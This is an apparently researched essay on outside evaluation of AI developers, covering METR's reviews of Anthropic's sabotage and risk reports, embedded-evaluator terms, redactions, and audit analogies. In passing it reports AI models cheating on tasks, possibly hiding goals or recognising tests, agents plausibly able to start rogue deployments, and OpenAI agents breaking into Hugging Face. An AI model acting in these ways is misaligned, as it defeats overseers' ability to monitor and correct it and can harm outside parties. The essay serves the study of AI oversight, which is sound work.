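Readers who had only Anthropic's public text would have worried too much about some points and too little about others. An expert might reasonably have asked why the score on rare misbehaviour was missing, and could not have found the answer there. The expert would have had no particular reason to distrust the experiment on side tasks, but it contained a mistake that made the model look more dangerous than it was. METR's reaction still seems right to me, because a team that has missed one flaw may have missed others, and the next one might make a model look safer than it is.

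METR marks the doubts that Anthropic resolved privately, so readers at least know that an answer exists. Sometimes METR reports the answer itself, as with the cheating. It could not do so for the refusals, so readers have to trust that the explanation was good. METR also said it had not reviewed whether Anthropic should have included each of these private answers in the report. Anthropic did add the missing information about the test of rare misbehaviour to the version it sent METR on March 3.

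These answers seem to have mattered more than the redactions. METR had read all five redacted passages and said they did not greatly influence its conclusions.

### The early warning threshold

In October 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report and described the exercise as relatively lightweight. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed two weeks later. Anthropic had given METR a private version of the report and extensive internal data for that review.

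METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had said in August that it didn't believe its models had reached this threshold. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes it as the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems.) By the time its models reach the threshold, Anthropic plans to have made them harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely.

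METR could agree with Anthropic that the risk was low and still disagree about the threshold, because the threshold is meant to give warning before the danger arrives. The disagreement matters because the threshold determines when Anthropic has to have its stronger precautions ready. A reviewer who had asked only whether the risk was low would have agreed with Anthropic and not raised the issue of the threshold.

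METR said it was plausible, not certain, that the models had crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Based on her reading of her colleagues' work and Anthropic's policy, it seemed to her that Anthropic had already crossed it. However, she was commenting on an investigation of the company in October, so she may have been right about October even if Anthropic was right about July.

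METR also said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In the two sabotage reviews, METR had mostly criticised Anthropic's arguments while accepting its conclusions. This time it had far more internal data, and it questioned one of the conclusions. The greater access is a likely reason for the change. Another possible reason is that the models were much stronger by then, so Anthropic had less room for error in saying that they were below a threshold.

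### What the company still controls

In a review, METR checks whether a developer's claims hold up, whereas in an independent assessment it chooses its own question and the evidence needed to answer it. METR published one of each on November 5. The review examined what Anthropic had written in August, while METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) set out to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's research, regardless of what Anthropic had said about it.

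A reviewer is likely to miss a danger that the developer's report leaves out. Anthropic's sabotage reports cover models acting on their own, but not other harms such as people misusing the models. So when METR questioned Anthropic about sabotage in February 2026, it had no reason to ask about the biological-weapons filters that were off for contractors.

METR did notice a smaller omission. In the 2025 report, Anthropic had listed assumptions that had to remain true for its conclusion to cover later models. One was that no other major AI developer used Claude at scale. This mattered because a model might have more opportunities for sabotage at a company with weaker safeguards. Anthropic left this assumption out of the report on Opus 4.6, and METR asked Anthropic to restore it. Having reviewed the earlier report presumably helped METR notice the omission, which is an argument for using the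 same reviewer again.

Anthropic also supplies most of the evidence. In the pilot, it gave METR estimates of how much it had scaled up training between models, and METR could not directly verify them. METR can make its own measurements, such as its counts of cheating, but only on models it can access.

Anthropic also chooses the reviewer. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models, according to KSL. A reviewer that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient even if it isn't paid. In March, Anthropic could also have vetoed publication. The November review is some evidence that METR isn't too lenient, because it disputed an important claim in the same month that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public for the first time. But Anthropic could still have picked a less expert reviewer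 or no reviewer.

A developer that invites a capable reviewer exposes itself to more criticism than one that doesn't. In the first version of its March review, METR listed eight significant issues and 15 minor ones with a single Anthropic report. OpenAI took a similar risk when it gave METR the raw reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR then reported how often the model had cheated. A company that keeps reviewers out gets no such list, though its reports could easily have more faults. Ranking developers by the number of published objections would therefore penalize those that allow outside review.

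### What Anthropic changed

Both sabotage reports improved during review, at least in METR's opinion.

| Review | Issues in the earlier version | Issues in the later version |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October 2025 | 17 minor, 6 significant | 9 minor, 3 significant |
| Opus 4.6, March 2026 | 15 minor, 8 significant | 9 minor, 6 significant |

The pilot's figures understate how much was repaired, because some of the 12 later issues were new. The figures also include objections that Anthropic answered in conversation without changing the report. In March, METR attributed the removals to Anthropic's revisions.

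One of the two significant objections that disappeared in March was about how dangerous goals might arise. Anthropic had written mainly about reinforcement learning, and METR pointed out that other stages of training could also produce such goals. After the revision, METR moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on the claim that Anthropic's training was unlikely to create them. The other objection was that Anthropic had not said clearly which abilities a model would need for sabotage.

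METR's two main objections remained after the revision. METR was still uncertain whether Opus 4.6 could hide its goals, and it still thought there was too little evidence about the limits of the model's abilities. It also repeated its request for the missing assumption about other developers. Anthropic had 20 days between sharing the first draft and sending the revised one, which is long enough to explain an argument better but probably too short to design tests that a model can't recognise as tests.

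Anthropic may have later acted on some of the advice. In 2025, METR suggested evaluating how well the company's monitoring catches misbehaviour, and in March it recommended studying the effects of models recognising tests. Anthropic's August 2026 report has a section on evaluations of its automated monitoring, and it lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. But Anthropic's own researchers work on both problems and might have added both anyway. The correction about the chain of thought is much better evidence of METR's influence, because Anthropic had given a different answer before METR pressed it.

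Decisions that changed because of a review are harder to find. The two sabotage reviews could not have affected whether Anthropic released the models, because it had already released them. The November review came out a few weeks before the news that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. METR may have contributed to that decision, but Anthropic's chief executive had called for the industry to slow down in September, before METR finished its work. Public documents don't show what Anthropic would have done without the review.

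### How often companies respond to outside findings

Showing how AI developers usually treat criticism requires more than several reviews of one company's reports. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues at Harvard's Belfer Center looked for public signs that companies had acted on outsiders' findings. They extracted 1,120 separate findings from 449 evaluation reports published by government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026.

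Most of those findings didn't call for a response. Casper and colleagues kept 211 that were adverse, came from actual tests, and concerned an identifiable model or developer. Each also had to describe something that might be a credible safety hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks, so a company couldn't easily object that the researchers had imposed an outside standard. The researchers had set criteria for significant risk in advance, and 179 of the 211 findings met them.

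They then searched for a specific and proportionate response to each of the 179. A response counted if the company had publicly documented a particular remedy, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. They found none for 154 of the 179, or 86%. Policy responses were not much more common. The researchers documented some uptake by policymakers for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action.

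This definition is strict and probably misses many responses. A company counts as not having responded if it repairs a fault quietly, or announces the repair without saying who found the fault. The same is true if it withdraws an old model for other reasons before fixing the fault. If companies had silently fixed half of the 154, the true rate of repair would be 57% rather than 14%. Casper and colleagues conclude that there is limited public evidence of consistent responses, which is a weaker claim than saying that companies ignore what outsiders tell them.

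The definition also leaves out most of what METR achieved with Anthropic. Adding a missing test score or correcting a statement about training makes a report more accurate but is not a safeguard. Much of what outsiders know about those corrections also comes from METR, whereas Casper and colleagues required documentation by the company. A study that counted revised reports might find that companies respond more often, but a reader who cares mainly about dangerous models would be right to value those responses less.

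A company might credit an outside tester for a repair that its engineers had already planned, out of courtesy or because outside testing looks good. So the 25 findings with a documented response are not 25 proven cases of influence either. Establishing cause requires knowing what the company intended before it heard about the finding. Dated drafts and first answers can show this, as they did with the chain of thought in the pilot, but companies rarely publish them.

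Casper and colleagues compared AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. A developer could voluntarily adopt part of this by publishing management responses to outside reviews, as aid agencies do, but outsiders still wouldn't know what it would have done without the reviews.

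## Evaluators inside the company, and what they may publish

METR's reviews started from documents that Anthropic had written, so METR mostly looked at dangers Anthropic had already thought of. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works on a developer's premises or in its systems, with access like an employee's. They can search internal messages, look up data the developer didn't offer, and ask an engineer why a safeguard has an exception.

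Having evaluators inside the company helps most with facts that its leaders don't know. For example, an evaluator who could talk to the teams working with Anthropic's contractors might have heard that the biological-weapons filters were off.

The chance of hearing about such a fault depends on whom the evaluator can talk to. Suppose 2% of a company's staff know about a broken safeguard, and an evaluator interviews 15 employees at random. The chance that at least one of them knows is 1 − 0.98¹⁵, or about 26%, and the fault still has to come up in the interview. If the company picks the 15 and happens to leave out everyone who knows, the chance is zero. An evaluator who can search internal messages might also find the fault there, if someone has written about it.

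The drawback is that the public has to take the evaluator's word for much of the evidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions, but that some of the relevant information could help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore shows that information to evaluators and has them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. How much the public can rely on those conclusions depends a good deal on what the evaluators are free to write.

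### The Frontier Risk Report

According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR's early evaluations with Anthropic, OpenAI and others were pilots, and the companies had made no formal commitment to give it access. In February 2026 METR began a more ambitious pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and in May it published the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

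METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It assessed each company as a whole, so it could run the exercise periodically without waiting for a new model to launch.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. The companies also supplied unpublished information about how staff used and monitored AI and how fast the models were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what non-public information METR could disclose. METR wrote the public report after these decisions. The companies received a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. In response to their comments, METR made minor edits for accuracy and added some information.

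A company could receive unwelcome findings in private before anyone discussed what to publish, so its staff had less reason to withhold information. This order partly separates learning from accountability. METR concluded that the AI agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but couldn't have made them very hard to stop.

The companies could also withdraw without the public knowing, at any point before they approved the release of their information. If a fifth company had joined, disliked its private report and withdrawn, the public report could have looked the same. METR offered this option because it needed good working relationships with the companies, and it says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

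The same need affected the text of the report. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and the companies removed a number of interesting details without any such note. METR also set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. One reader commented that METR seemed to need the relationship more than the companies did.

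Leaving out a claim that METR couldn't defend seems reasonable. The lack of comparisons was probably a greater loss to readers, because a company with unusually weak monitoring would have faced little pressure to catch up with the other three.

### Veto, redaction and the right to mention it

Suppose an embedded evaluator finds that a company's filter misses 12% of dangerous requests because it doesn't read text inside images. The company has a good reason to hide the cause from attackers, who could exploit it.

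A company with a veto can block the whole report, and the public may never learn that anyone tested the filter. If the company has only a right to redact, it can remove the words about images, but the evaluator can still publish the finding that the filter has a serious gap. A broad right to redact can come close to a veto if it also lets the company remove the 12% figure and any description of the gap.

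Readers are better off if the evaluator is allowed to say that the company removed something. Otherwise, they could mistake the remaining text for everything the evaluator had to say. An evaluator who is also allowed to dispute a redaction can add that the 12% figure would not have helped an attacker and should have stayed in.

OpenAI ran a pilot from July 21 to August 11, 2026, in which one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research examined the company's internal monitoring of AI agents, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but they were escorted on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

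In the pilot with METR and Redwood, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions. OpenAI said it had since repaired every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs. The pilot may well have taught OpenAI a great deal, but an outsider reading the summary couldn't tell what was missing or whether the repairs worked. The two evaluators said they expected more transparency in future.

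METR's four criteria for redactions are scope, justification, balance and materiality. In the invented case of the filter, they would raise roughly these questions:

- **Scope:** did the company remove only the kinds of information that the agreement covers?
- **Justification:** would publishing the passage really help an attacker or a competitor?
- **Balance:** did the company remove reassuring and alarming evidence alike, or cut the 12% while keeping a better result for another filter?
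- **Materiality:** would readers reach a different conclusion, or hold it with different confidence, if they saw what was missing?

Readers who know the agreed categories and the company's reasons can partly judge scope and justification, but they need help from someone who has read both versions to judge balance.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its terms for embedded evaluators on October 15, 2026, after difficult negotiations. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The day before the announcement, METR had asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about any redactions or limits on access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cites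 a person familiar with the talks as saying that Anthropic had recently become more open.

The company is developing three tiers.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | Without approval, but subject to redactions that the evaluator can publicly challenge | None named |
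| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

SecureBio, the biosecurity non-profit that made the virology test, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, and has talked to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

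Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can describe and dispute without revealing the redacted content.

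News reports differ on whether METR may see customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. An earlier CNA story, *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, lists them as things METR might see but Anthropic could redact. According to the later CNA story, METR can't see them at all. The difference matters because only an evaluator who has read a passage can tell the public whether it affected the conclusion. Withholding customer data probably has little effect on METR's work. Withholding architecture details could matter more, since a change in a model's design might make its written reasoning a less reliable guide to what it is doing.

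### OpenAI's first phase

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's description of their work, which mostly concerns alignment and safeguards during training and internal use.

Apollo Research will put six people on the project for four months. They will assess whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, whether strong tests bring out such behaviour, whether models have attempted it inside OpenAI, and whether staff could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to let METR assess its monitoring. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Transluce will examine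 OpenAI's alignment tests for gaps.

Goodfire's researchers, by contrast, will analyse what happens inside models to help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but the work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work. It could still make the models safer, but it won't do much to help outsiders check OpenAI's claims.

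Apollo disclosed its terms in the most detail. It will publish two reports, each describing Apollo's methods and the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

Apollo has less freedom to publish what OpenAI employees tell it. It can do so only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule sensibly guards against employees' mistakes, but it can also let OpenAI decide whether details of its own failures are published. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a weekend, Apollo can report this if it can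 find the gap in the logs. Without access to those logs, it needs OpenAI's confirmation.

Apollo's staff can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all. She also pointed out that none of them could read the company's internal Slack messages.

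OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can ask the company for statements about things they learned informally.

### The September pledges

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to accepting them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised evaluators "employee-like access". The table compares the two companies' terms. Where terms may differ among OpenAI's assessors, it uses Apollo's.

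| | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI's first phase |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Resources selected for each assessment, such as source code, training data and saved versions of a model |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Approved staff, with OpenAI's involvement before substantive talks with others |
| Exclusions | Customer data, privileged information and model architecture, in one account | Internal Slack, and anything OpenAI withholds for security, technical or intellectual-property reasons |
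| Publication | No veto; METR can dispute narrow redactions in public | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence; Apollo can explain the effect |
| Who chooses the evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI |

*OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*, a Russian report by the-geek.ru on Apollo's pilot, gives the grounds on which OpenAI can withhold information.

OpenAI's terms don't give assessors employee-like access, because an employee can ask a colleague in another team a question without first telling the company. Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion, although he welcomed the programme and thought OpenAI had chosen good assessors. He also noticed that OpenAI presented the programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement among AI companies, without mentioning Altman's stronger promise.

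Within their assignments, the assessors may see more than most employees do. METR can sample from saved versions of the model in OpenAI's largest training run, read the monitoring records and set its own priorities for the investigation. This access could uncover a great deal about that run, but it covers only a small part of the company. An evaluator confined to it would be unlikely to find a fault like Anthropic's missing filters, which had nothing to do with training.

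Anthropic has come closer to meeting its pledge, at least on paper. But it has given this access to only one evaluator, and most of what the public knows about the terms comes from Anthropic. Its commitment to narrow redactions will be more credible once METR publishes a finding that Anthropic would have preferred to keep private.

### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

METR's assessment of research at Anthropic, published on November 5, shows that an outside evaluator can learn a lot inside a company, though little of it may reach the public. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the one it announced in October. The work began before the embedded programme, and Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, described the two as separate.

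From August 12 to October 29, METR studied whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from using AI in the research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on the study. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

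METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was highly uncertain about this figure and said it wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. The team also had some internal disagreements, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

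The most concrete published evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI uses to combine scores from many benchmarks. METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval doesn't include all the uncertainty. When METR tried other reasonable ways to analyse the data, it got results from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

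An outsider couldn't have made the same estimate, because it relies partly on unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three of them, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Mowshowitz notes in his newsletter, thezvi, that with only the public models, one could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and not a lasting change in speed. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models.

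METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. On the simplest reading, if the current rate is twice the old one and AI provides 80% of the increase, then without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

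Anthropic's employees gave far higher estimates, saying in informal Slack polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because people had put little effort into them and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. For example, if AI makes half the work of building a model 12 times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole job gets only about 1.8 times faster (1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.8).

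AI was mostly assisting people. METR understood that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life". METR saw no convincing evidence that a bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, would take effect within 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the work, and it thought it might have missed some.

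METR's overall estimate could be too high or too low. The index favours tasks with easily checked answers, so it may exaggerate improvement on messier work, and Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow. But further automation could already be pushing the rate above the estimate.

### What Anthropic removed, and why

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. For the public version, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material included estimates of algorithmic progress (improvement in training methods), key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR said the public therefore had to rely on METR's judgement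 more than it considered ideal.

McCandlish, who is also Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the redactions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he thought revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He also said Anthropic was still weighing the pros and cons.

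The safety argument has some force, because if a particular training method explains much of the acceleration, publishing the method would probably spread it. But Anthropic would have a commercial reason to hide the same method even if it posed no danger, so outsiders can't tell from the redaction which reason was decisive. Anthropic's competitors and members of the public worried about Anthropic would want to see much of the same evidence.

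Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, complained that the public had received a conclusion without the evidence, and thezvi particularly regretted the redaction of the bottleneck analysis. Readers need that analysis to judge whether the acceleration will continue, which may matter more than how large it is now.

The redactions get a mixed result on METR's four criteria. The agreement allowed them, but its scope was so broad that meeting this criterion means little. Anthropic's stated reason is plausible for at least some of the redacted text. The missing evidence was clearly important. On the balance criterion, METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so an outsider can't tell whether the full report would have been more alarming.

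Anthropic might have been able to reveal more without publishing its methods. For instance, METR could have given one estimate based only on public evidence and another based on all the evidence, so that readers could see how much the non-public evidence changed the estimate. Comparing the 1.7 in the Haiku system card with METR's 1.9 is a small example of this.

METR's access also revealed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", as Brinsa reports. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied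 an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

The public sentence may have stated the central estimate fairly, but it concealed how close that estimate was to two, the level at which Anthropic's early warning threshold applied. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Nobody with only the public version could have made this objection, and Anthropic could have prevented it by changing a few words.

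McCandlish promised on November 5 that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its progress "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy. That report would be most useful for checking METR's work if it gave the range of Anthropic's estimates and explained any disagreement with METR. If it only repeated METR's figure without the missing evidence, readers would have a second opinion from people who had seen the same confidential information, but they still couldn't test either opinion.

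### Proof without disclosure

Cryptography could reduce the need for trust in one part of this process. A developer can publish a commitment to a model, a short code that fixes its exact weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without revealing them. When the model answers a question, the developer can attach a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical certificate that the committed model really produced that answer. If *w* stands for the secret weights, *c* for the published commitment, *x* for the question and *y* for the answer, the developer proves that it knows some *w* for which

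$$\mathrm{Commit}(w) = c \quad \text{and} \quad f(w, x) = y$$

where *f* is the procedure for running the model. Anyone can check the certificate without seeing *w*. A developer that had secretly used another model would have almost no chance of producing a valid one.

With such proofs, readers wouldn't need an evaluator's word that a benchmark score came from a particular model. A developer could prove the score while keeping the individual answers private. It could also attach proofs to the answers customers get, to show that they come from the model it tested. These proofs have so far taken far more computing power than running the model, so developers would probably use them on only a sample of the largest models' outputs.

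The evaluator would still have to find out whether the developer had left a stronger model out of the comparison, chosen a poor test or prepared the model badly. A model that recognises a test and behaves well in it would still produce valid proofs. A certificate that a filter ran on one conversation wouldn't reveal that the filter was off for contractors on another system. No proof of a model's outputs could establish that AI caused 80% of an acceleration, because that estimate depends on interviews, records and judgement about what would have happened without AI.

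### How independent are the evaluators?

Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no payment, but Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI are among the companies that have given it model access and free tokens (units of model use), according to METR's *Featured Research*. METR might manage without one company's free tokens, but losing access would be much worse, because METR can't assess an unreleased model without it.

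METR acknowledged in the November assessment that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It criticised the redactions anyway, which is some evidence of independence. But readers can't see the objections an evaluator decides not to raise, and METR had admitted in the Frontier Risk Report that working relationships influenced some of its decisions.

The company can also change the work while it is under way. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and improving capabilities, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic may have had an innocent reason, and METR was able to tell the public about the change, but the decision kept an outsider from checking one of the best measures of whether Anthropic's priorities match its claims about them.

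Conflicts of interest can arise for individuals too. One member of the METR team had talked to Anthropic about a job, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. Such cases are hard to avoid, because the people best able to assess an AI company are often the people it wants to hire. A whole organisation can have a similar conflict. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

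AI companies worry about independence too, because evaluators might carry secrets to a rival. METR works with several competitors at once, so it could reveal something by accident, perhaps by asking one company a question prompted by what it saw at another. Strict confidentiality reduces this danger, but it also stops METR from explaining some of its conclusions. Using a separate evaluator for each company would help prevent leaks, but then nobody could notice that one company's safeguards were much weaker than another's.

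Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the way regulators station examiners in large banks. The analogy fits the daily access, but Anthropic and OpenAI, unlike banks, choose their examiners and could presumably decline to renew an arrangement with one who caused trouble.

Embedded evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk. OpenAI dismissed three people who had worked on safety, and they later said they feared the company was retreating from its promise about embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating a July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR had published an investigation of that attack. Korbak wrote that the promise of employee-like access now looked like "an awkward overpromise". Boise State Public Radio's report doesn't give OpenAI's reasons for the dismissals,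 so it is unclear from that report whether they were related to the employees' dealings with evaluators.

Even if they didn't, other employees may now wonder what they can safely tell an evaluator. An engineer who is unsure whether a detail is confidential can avoid trouble by saying nothing. A company could make that less likely by writing down in advance what staff may share with evaluators and promising not to punish anyone who follows those rules.

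## What an audit would add

Suppose a developer hires a firm to audit its filter so that outsiders will believe it stops at least 95% of requests for help with biological weapons. The firm starts from a written standard, which might specify how many requests to test, in which languages and on which products. It chooses its own evidence, such as conversations drawn at random from every product's logs. It then gives an opinion in defined terms: the claim is accurate in all important respects, it isn't, or the firm couldn't get enough evidence to tell. A named auditor signs the opinion and can lose a licence or face a lawsuit if the work was careless.

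METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports have only some of these features. METR defines its ratings and gives its reasons, but it wrote the rating scheme itself, and Anthropic supplied most of the evidence. A reader who thinks METR was too lenient has nobody to appeal to. A test has even fewer of these features, since a laboratory can run one accurately without judging whether the developer's claim is true. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI still has no agreed standard for a rigorous audit. People who propose one therefore borrow heavily from finance.

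### How auditors check company accounts

A company's managers prepare its accounts under rules they didn't write. The auditor can't check every transaction, so it tests a sample of invoices and asks the bank to confirm the company's balances. It also examines internal controls, such as a rule that two people must approve a large payment, because good controls make errors less likely in the transactions it didn't test. Brundage and colleagues suggest treating a developer's system cards like accounts and its safety and security measures like internal controls.

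An auditor who does a modest amount of work offers "limited" assurance, which usually means only that nothing seemed wrong. "Reasonable" assurance takes more work and justifies more confidence, though not certainty. If a company withholds important records, the auditor has to qualify the opinion or decline to give one. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to similarly count an unjustified refusal against the developer. METR had no such rule when Anthropic dropped the planned check of its computing power, so readers had to draw their own conclusions.

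Financial audits have also failed badly. A company usually chooses and pays its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to keep the client happy. The US energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so Andersen risked losing both if it objected to the accounts. The consulting also meant Andersen was auditing work it had helped design. After Enron collapsed, the US Sarbanes–Oxley Act reduced such conflicts and created a board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. That board has repeatedly found auditors following procedures in a way that could miss larger problems. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its reported cash probably didn't exist, although its auditor had approved its accounts for years.

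Auditors promise only reasonable assurance, but many people believe an audit guarantees the absence of fraud. The same misunderstanding could easily arise in AI, because a reader who sees "audited" beside "low risk" may assume the auditor would have caught a lie.

### Who would pay?

Philanthropists and AI companies currently fund most outside assessment. Brundage and colleagues list other possible sources, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator, large customers and an industry levy. They don't recommend any of these, because there is little evidence on how well they work.

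Insurers look promising because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But an insurer's losses stop at the policy limit or at its own bankruptcy, so it has less reason to pay for a careful estimate of a catastrophe that would exceed both. A levy doesn't have that weakness, though someone would still have to choose the auditors.

In other fields, auditors are often expected to get no more than 10% or 15% of their annual fees from one client. An AI auditor that worked only for leading developers would need at least seven clients paying similar fees to stay within the 15% limit, and there may not be seven such developers willing to hire it. The auditor could take on other work, or regulators could set a higher limit and accept that the auditor would depend more on each client.

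Working closely with a company's staff can threaten auditors' independence, as money can. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who work alongside employees come to see them almost as friends, which makes it difficult to criticise the company. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Auditors who stay away from the office avoid this but learn less from conversation. Rotating the auditors who work inside a company might preserve some of both advantages.

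### Four levels of assurance

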